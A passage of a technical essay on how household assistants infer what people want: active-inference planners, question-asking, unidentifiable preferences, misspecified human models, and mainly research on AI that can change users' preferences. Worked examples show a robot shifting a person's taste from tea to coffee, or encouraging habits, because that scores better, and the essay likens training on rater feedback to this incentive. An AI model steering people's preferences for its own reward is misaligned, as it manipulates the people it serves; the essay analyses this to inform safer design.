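In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people behave as though they valued information. Twenty-five participants made 120 pairs of choices while the researchers recorded their brain activity. One path through a forest always yielded 6 apples. The other yielded between 0 and 12, depending on a context that changed at random. On some trials, participants could give a ranger one apple to learn the context before choosing a path.

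Participants usually paid. After a correction for the number of parameters, an active-inference model with adjustable weights on its information terms fitted their choices better than two basic reinforcement-learning models, one of which planned with a model of the task.

Paying the ranger was also profitable. The risky path averages 9.6 apples in the good context and 2.4 in the bad one, so someone who knows the context can average 7.8 apples, compared with 6 for someone who doesn't. The ranger's answer is worth 1.8 apples and costs one. A planner that maximized only apples and took into account how it would use the answer would ask every time once it knew the odds. The payments alone therefore don't show that people value information for its own sake.

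The choice of path is more informative. Participants told that the context was bad still took the risky path at first, earning fewer apples but learning the odds. They may have been curious, or they may have wanted to use what they learned in later trials. When they didn't know the context, both paths yielded the same number of apples on average, and they could learn more from the risky one, yet they took the two about equally often.

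None of this bears directly on how to build an assistant. The participants were learning about their own rewards, the ranger couldn't become impatient, and nobody had to infer what another person wanted. If people do value information for its own sake, including that in the robot's model of the person would help explain why someone opens an unmarked tin, but it doesn't imply that the robot should value information the same way.

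### Mazes and robots

Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, compared planners with and without the information term in a small maze. The agent can settle for a safe ending worth 0.33 or try for a goal worth 1, but the goal is in one of two places and the wrong place is worth −1. Visiting a cue reveals where the goal is. The visit uses up a step, carries a small penalty and drops the agent at a random location, so the agent also has to adapt its later moves to where it lands. Planners without the term didn't seek the cue. Planners with the term but with fixed sequences of moves couldn't reliably use what they learned. The agents that solved the maze had both the term and plans that adapted to what they observed.

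The result doesn't establish that foresight is insufficient without curiosity, because the planners without the curiosity term had an unusual kind of foresight: their plans could make later moves depend on the true location of the goal. Nuijten and de Vries intend this to represent what the agent would do after seeing the cue, but the formula also allows it on routes that never visit the cue. These planners therefore, like the QMDP heuristic, gain nothing by looking. A planner whose moves depended on its own beliefs would calculate that guessing averages zero, the safe ending gives 0.33 and the cue makes 1 possible. It would visit the cue for the reward alone, as the reward-only agent with six steps of foresight did in the Tiger problem.

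Nuijten and colleagues report a similar advantage for the full score in three grid worlds. In their plans, too, actions depend on the state of the world, with no separate record of what the agent knows. Both studies support including the term in planners of this kind. But neither study includes a person who answers questions, and no one seems to have compared the same question-asking robot with and without the term, which would settle the matter for assistants.

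Some assistants ask questions without a term that values information for its own sake. Idrees, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback*, designed one called D4GR for people with cognitive impairments such as dementia, who may lose track of a task and have limited attention. It watches someone wash their hands or make tea or coffee, through sensors that are sometimes wrong. It can wait, ask whether the person has just done a particular step, or suggest the next one. When it plans ahead, it considers how its own beliefs might change.

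In 880 simulated trials, D4GR asked 68% fewer questions than a version that always asked the correct clarifying question. That version was 3% more accurate about the person's goal and 7% more accurate about their next action, so most of its questions improved accuracy very little. But a system that never asked questions also came close to D4GR's accuracy. With the noisiest sensors, D4GR was better by about 1% on goals and by 2% to 4% on actions, but slightly worse when the person was also pursuing several goals at once.

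D4GR is a poor test of whether questions arise from the task alone, because its reward function scores the questions directly. The robot gets +5 for asking when the person is making a mistake and −5 for asking when they aren't, or for asking about the wrong action. That may explain why better sensors hardly changed how often it asked, since the simulated person still made mistakes that it was rewarded for catching. In the kitchen, it asked at 31% of steps when the sensors were 80% accurate and at 30% when they were 99% accurate.

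Idrees and colleagues also found that planning ahead takes more computing time. In the kitchen, D4GR needed 11 to 14 seconds per step, compared with less than half a second for the system that never asked questions.

### Keeping the questions useful

The simplest remedy is to count information only about states that matter to the task. The robot arm's broker does this by asking only which pair of objects the user wants. In the kitchen, this rule removes the questions about colour and the text message, but it leaves the useless last question about the drink, because that question is about a state that matters. The designer must also decide in advance which states matter, so the agent loses the benefit for unforeseen tasks.

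A penalty for each question can't separate good questions from bad ones unless the planner can. A robot that compares fixed sequences expects 0.368 nats from both the first question about the drink and the question about the colour, so any penalty that stops one stops the other. With a planner that anticipates how its beliefs will change, a penalty of 0.4 removes the colour question and keeps the first question about the drink, though it also rules out the further pair worth 0.216. If the penalty is meant to represent the burden on the person, the designer should set it by how much the person minds being asked. Raising it until the robot stops asking would give a number that doesn't measure that burden.

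An agent that plans through its future beliefs and drops the term handles every row of the table correctly. The REVOIR assistant works roughly this way, one question at a time. The method depends on the model being right about which tasks will come and how the person answers. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* also notes that the guarantee for the recursive scheme assumes exact inference, which the practical version generally doesn't perform.

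An agent can compromise between the method that takes less computation and the more accurate one. Wei describes older planners that switch into an information-gathering mode when their uncertainty is high, and others that skip the computationally demanding calculation when information has little value. An assistant could likewise use information gain to shortlist questions about the drink, then work out for those few whether an answer, or a pair of answers, would change what it serves.

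## Whether preferences can be inferred correctly and left unchanged

The calculations about questions assumed that the robot knows how a person's choices and answers depend on what they want, and that what they want doesn't change while the robot is learning about it. Every method of linking the robot's goals to the person's goals requires both assumptions, because the robot's goals will then depend on what it believes about z, even if that belief is wrong.

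### Why watching someone may not reveal what they want

Suppose someone takes tea every morning. They may like tea, or they may prefer coffee and wrongly think it has run out. Suppose also that the person has a 0.3 probability of making that mistake, whatever they prefer, and that anyone who makes it always takes tea. Otherwise, people take the drink they want 80% of the time, as before. One tea choice raises the robot's belief in "wants tea" from 0.5 to only 0.66. After ten tea choices, the belief is back down to 0.56, whereas a robot that ignores the possible mistake reaches 0.999999. The belief falls because a tea lover who knew about the coffee would probably have taken it at least once in ten mornings, so the unbroken run suggests that the person thinks tea is the only option.

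The strength of a preference is also ambiguous, because plain choices reveal only the product of strength and precision. A strength of 1 with a precision of 2 gives tea a probability of 0.88, and so does a strength of 2 with a precision of 1. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an observer who assumes the wrong precision infers the right preferences multiplied by a constant. If the robot assumes β = 2 for someone whose β is 1, it infers every preference at half its strength. It still picks the right drink, but it underestimates how much trouble the tea is worth to that person. A person who never lapsed would reveal even less, because only the frequency of lapses shows how strong a preference is.

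The product of precision and preference also stays the same if both change sign. Someone who dislikes tea by 2 nats and tends to pick whatever they like least (β = −1) takes tea 88% of the time as well.

### Any preference can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this kind of ambiguity into a theorem. They explain behaviour by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer gets a large advantage, since it already knows exactly what the person would do in every state. Even so, for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner such that

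p(R) = π

The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

An observer might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function, and they find three useless explanations among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
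- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, lapses included.
- The person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of everything they do.

Any explanation of a person's behaviour has to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of it. Each of these explanations adds only a few instructions to that description. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation also takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's real preferences from their exact opposite.

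The ambiguity limits what a cautious robot can guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. If the robot serves one drink, and each drink is worth between −1 and 1, the largest loss is 2. A robot that flips a coin between tea and coffee can lose 1 on average, and no other rule guarantees a smaller loss.

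The claim about simplicity is less secure than the theorem. It depends on which programming languages count as reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture, with informal arguments, that the true explanation is more complex than the useless ones. They also see "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The kitchen robot has one built in, because in its model people score actions by G_z and choose with a positive β. The designer has to justify that assumption with something other than observations of the person.

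### What narrows the possibilities

The robot can test for the false belief by changing the situation. If it puts the coffee next to the kettle and the person still takes tea, the false belief no longer explains the choice. Varying the situation can also distinguish between reward functions that make the same behaviour optimal in one setting, as Armstrong and Mindermann accept. But it can't distinguish someone who prefers tea from someone who prefers coffee and picks what they like least, because both would take tea with the coffee in full view.

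The robot can infer the preference more directly, despite the false belief, by asking what the person would like if both drinks were available. Suppose it asks after ten tea choices, and the answer is right 90% of the time. If the person says "coffee", the robot's probability for "wants tea" falls from 0.56 to 0.12. The robot that never allowed for the false belief treats the same answer as a slip and stays at 0.99999.

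An answer is still behaviour, so the theorem applies to it, and a perfectly irrational person would answer wrongly. But the assumption that people usually answer simple questions honestly is much weaker than a theory of how they plan, and it is easier to check.

Combining several kinds of feedback helps because they are subject to different errors. Not knowing about the coffee distorts what someone takes but not their answer to a hypothetical question. Politeness distorts answers and smiles, but probably not what someone pours when they are alone. Combining feedback helps less if the same error affects every kind, for example if the person misunderstands what the robot can make.

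A designer can also build particular errors into the model of the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites earlier methods that allow for a person's uncertainty or learn how they fall short of the ideal, but objects that they all assume the person's policy is fixed. Someone's policy changes as they learn to use a new coffee machine. They may drink tea for the first week because they haven't worked out the buttons, and a model with a constant error rate would count that week as heavily as any later one as evidence of their preferences.

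### What a wrong model of the person costs

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that small errors in the model can cause either small or large errors in the inferred preferences.

Hong and colleagues' negative result applies when actions vary continuously, such as how much milk someone pours. For any set of observed actions, the true model of the person can differ from the assumed one by as little as you like and still lead to a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions observed. If the person poured 31.4 ml, the true model might have a narrow spike at 31.4 ml for people who like weak tea. The spike hardly affects how much people pour in general, but it completely changes what this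 observation means. They consider such cases unlikely in practice because someone would have to choose the spike to match the data.

Their positive result rules out spikes by assuming that both models are strongly log-concave in the preference parameters θ. Roughly, this means that as a preference gets stronger, an action that has become less likely can't become more likely again. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ D_KL( true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour ) ]

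θ* stands for the preferences the observer would infer with the true model of the person, and θ̃ for those it infers with the assumed model. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood falls on either side of its peak. A better model of the person therefore lowers the upper limit on the error in the inferred preferences.

Suppose the person in the kitchen has β = 1 and takes tea 80% of the time, the robot assumes β = 2, and preferences range from −2 to 2 nats. The two models diverge by 0.115 nats, and c is 0.071. The robot infers a preference of 0.69 instead of the true value of 1.39, a squared error of 0.48. The theorem's bound is loose, since it allows a squared error of up to 3.2, and it applies only to the inferred parameters. Hong and colleagues point out that a new environment can turn a small disagreement about preferences into a large difference in outcomes.

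Their experiments used grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They simulated people with biases and also derived one bias from real players' demonstrations. In both cases, small errors in the model of the person didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

The results in *Human irrationality* (2021) seem less encouraging. The paper compared an observer that knew which kind of irrationality a simulated person had with one that always assumed the softmax rule with β = 10. In randomly generated decision problems and a driving task, using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. The softmax observer infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

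A robot can infer the wrong preference from a single choice. Suppose someone prefers cake to biscuits by 0.3 nats, but takes the biscuits on the table because they don't think far enough ahead to consider the cake in the next room. If the robot starts with even odds between a 0.3-nat preference for cake and one for biscuits, and assumes β = 10, this choice lowers its belief that the person prefers cake from 0.5 to 0.05.

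The two papers are compatible, because treating a short-sighted person as far-sighted is a large error. Designers need to know how far their own model is from real users, and they can't learn this from simulations in which the user behaves as the model assumes, such as the robot arm simulation. In the Minecraft study, the researchers did compare models with recordings of people, and the softmax-like builder was among the worst.

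### When the robot can change the preference

So far the robot has only observed z. The person's wish could drift, but nothing the robot did affected it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when it does. They put the person's reward function θ into the state and give it transitions that depend on the agent's action:

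T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The equivalent change in active inference is to let the transitions B for z depend on the robot's actions. The robot can then plan to change what someone wants, just as it plans to open the fridge.

Suppose the robot makes poor tea and good coffee. A tea lover is satisfied with its tea 60% of the time, and a coffee lover with its coffee 95% of the time. The robot prefers a satisfied person to a dissatisfied one by 3 nats. If it serves coffee to a tea lover, that person is certain to be dissatisfied that day but prefers coffee from then on. (Real tastes change more slowly, which would only delay the result.)

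Serving tea scores −1.2 a day. Changing the person's preference to coffee scores −3 on the first day and −0.15 on each day after that. A robot that plans two days ahead serves tea, but one that plans three or more days ahead changes the preference. Over 30 days, serving tea scores −36 and changing the preference scores −7.35. The robot has inferred z perfectly and has no preference for coffee itself, but it changes the person's preference because coffee lovers are easier for it to satisfy.

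Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can switch from the first to the second but not back. An agent that maximises satisfaction as the person experiences it will cause the switch if it plans far enough ahead and the average satisfaction afterwards can be higher than the best available without the switch. Short planning horizons remove some of these incentives but create others. For example, clickbait is rewarded immediately, and only an agent that plans further ahead accounts for the loss of trust that follows.

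#### Preferring a predictable person

The robot can gain from making a person more predictable even if it makes both drinks equally well. It always gets the drink right for someone who always wants tea. For someone who is equally likely to want either drink each morning, regardless of earlier days, it asks a question that gets a correct answer 90% of the time and then loses an average of 0.3 nats a day. This adds up to 9 nats over a month, before any penalty for asking, so a robot scored by satisfaction has a reason to encourage habits.

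Information gain creates the opposite incentive. The changeable person's answer provides 0.368 nats every morning, slightly more than the 0.3 nats lost, so a robot that values information gain and can ask without penalty does better if the person stays unpredictable. With a penalty above 0.068 nats per question, it does better with the steady person. Neither incentive depends on which kind of life the person would choose.

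#### Evidence that assistants change what people want

People's preferences change in response to the systems that serve them. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which writing assistants with built-in opinions changed both what users wrote and what they thought afterwards. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that relationship-seeking AI can make users see it as a friend instead of a tool, and can create demand for more AI companionship. Such AI is most appealing in single interactions, which is when developers usually collect preference data for training.

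Influence also makes preferences harder to infer. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that someone who keeps choosing the same thing may have had that preference all along, acquired it through earlier exposure, or both. If the robot serves coffee for a month and the person then asks for coffee, a robot that treats z as independent of its own actions will count the request as confirmation that coffee was the right choice from the start. The assistant CLIPS avoids a similar mistake by not treating its own actions as evidence.

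### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to change whose judgement counts. Here are the scores for the two plans over 30 days:

| Whose preferences score each cup | Serve tea | Switch the person to coffee | Better plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person's on that day | −36 | −7.35 | switch |
| The person's at the end | −36 | −4.5 | switch |
| The person's at the start | −36 | −90 | tea |

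Scoring by the person's final preferences gives the robot the strongest reason to change those preferences. It would do so even if it planned for only one day, because the person, now a coffee lover, would approve of the first cup in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because raters judge a response after reading it and the response can influence their judgement.

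#### Treating preferences as beyond the robot's reach

A designer can write B so that the robot's actions never affect z, whether or not they do in reality. The planner then predicts that a tea lover will hate all 30 coffees, so it serves tea. This is easy to build, and most of the models described earlier work this way.

The robot can still change people by accident. If the tea runs out and one day of coffee changes the person's taste, the robot follows the new preference. It can't deliberately avoid such effects because its model doesn't include them. Training can also bring back the incentive to change preferences. If a company keeps the versions of the robot with the best satisfaction ratings, the company will favour any version that happens to serve coffee early, even though no version planned to change the person's taste.

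Carroll and colleagues examine a stricter rule, under which the agent maximises current satisfaction but may only choose plans that let the person's preferences develop as they would have without it. In most of their examples, the only plan this rule allows is to do nothing. It would also forbid some help that people want, such as teaching and therapy. The rule requires an estimate of how the person would have changed without the robot, and nobody could know that after the robot had spent several years in the person's household.

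#### Judging by the original preferences

Scoring every cup by the person's original preferences stops the robot from switching them to coffee, but it also stops the robot from adapting to changes it didn't cause. If the person stops liking tea on the tenth day, the robot keeps serving it for the remaining twenty days, and each of those days scores −3 by the person's new preferences.

This objective can even give an agent a reason to influence someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. If his assistant is judged by his original ambition, it does best by encouraging him to become a poet and then keeping him at it even after he comes to hate it.

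*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) found that stronger anchoring to past preferences made people in a simulated population worse off across its experimental conditions, though updating the AI's model of users quickly may offset part of the harm. The paper also discusses a proposal by Pettigrew to weigh together the values of a person's past, present and future selves. The kitchen robot could give the original preferences a weight w and the current ones 1 − w. Somebody has to choose w, as with λ, and the robot leaves the tea lover alone over 30 days only if w is above 0.35.

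#### Requiring the person's endorsement

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that assistants will influence people and try to limit how. One of their constraints, reflective endorsement, allows a plan only if the person would still support it afterwards:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened and θ_T is the person's final preferences. D_refl is high if the person, looking back, would prefer some readily available alternative, and ε is how much regret the designer tolerates.

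The robot's plan passes a test of endorsement after the event, because the new coffee lover has no regrets. This test has the same weakness as scoring by the final preferences. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs, and in this case the protection would have to come mainly from those limits. Their framework is still a sketch, with no experiments, and it leaves open how to measure quantities such as D_refl.

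Asking a tea lover beforehand would block the switch, because they would presumably refuse it. But people can't always judge a change in advance. Paul, whom *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also cites, argues that some experiences transform a person's values. For instance, someone who has never had children may be unable to say what they would value as a parent.

Carroll and colleagues propose that the agent may follow a plan only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the plans that meet this condition, the agent must choose one that no other such plan improves on for some of those preferences without being worse for the rest. Suppose that, left alone for a month, the person makes their own tea and is satisfied half the time. The tea lover scores that month at −45 and a month of the robot's tea at −36.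 The coffee lover they might become scores both at −90, so the robot may serve tea. It may not turn the person into a coffee lover, because the tea lover scores a month of coffee at −90, which is worse than the −45 for inaction.

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Inaction does always pass the first step, but the second step rejects it whenever some plan is better for one version of the person and worse for none, as the robot's tea is here. The more serious problem is that a slight loss to any one version is enough for a veto. If the coffee lover would find the robot's tea even slightly worse than homemade, the robot couldn't make tea for someone who wants it, even though the coffee lover may never exist.

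Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. They assume that the agent knows the person's preferences and how they change, so better inference wouldn't solve the problem. The mathematics can't fully solve it either, because the numbers for the switch from tea to coffee could also describe a robot that helps someone lose their taste for cigarettes, which many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when a person's preferences change.

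### Is there a preference to find?

All of this assumes that z is definite and exists before the robot asks about it. Enactivists, who explain thinking as something people do through their bodies and surroundings, doubt that people understand each other by inferring such hidden states. Hipólito and van Es (2022), in *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference*, criticise theories that combine active inference with theory of mind. They write that in live interaction "there is little to infer", because people make the meaning of a situation together as they act. In their view, theory of mind treats a participant as a spectator who has to guess at hidden mental states. They also argue that accounts of how children learn are circular, because the child is supposed to acquire a culture by inference but needs the concepts of that culture to make the inferences.

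In the kitchen example, the objection is that someone may have no preference between tea and coffee until the robot reaches for the pot and they hold out a cup. Kanwal and Tran review much psychological research that supports this objection. Choosing something can make people like it more, especially if their initial preference was weak. What people say they prefer can also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference is itself an intervention.

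Hipólito and van Es supply much of the reply themselves. They accept that adults sometimes reason about what others think, and that newcomers to a culture have to, because they don't yet share its habits. A household robot is an extreme case of such a newcomer. They also treat active inference as a scientific instrument, so a model can predict behaviour without its parts existing inside the person. On that reading, z only has to help the robot predict which drink the person will like. Gallagher and Allen (2016), in *Active inference, enactivism and the hermeneutics of social cognition*, set out an enactivist reading of predictive models alongside two others, so enactivism and predictive modelling needn't exclude each other.

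This reply defends the use of a preference state, but the robot can still draw the wrong conclusion if that state has only two values. Suppose someone with no settled preference says yes 70% of the time to whichever drink the robot names. If the robot asks "Tea?" and expects a yes from 90% of tea lovers and 10% of coffee lovers, a yes raises its probability that the person prefers tea from 0.5 to 0.9. If it had asked "Coffee?" instead, it would have been just as likely to reach 0.9 for coffee.

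A designer can add a third value, "no settled preference". If all three values start out equally likely, a yes to "Tea?" raises the probability of tea to 0.53 and of no settled preference to 0.41. If the person then also says yes to "Coffee?", the probability of no settled preference rises to 0.73. Tea and coffee are now equally probable, so the robot has little reason to favour either drink. But its next offer may still affect what the person comes to like, so even with a better model of z, the designer has to choose which influence to allow.
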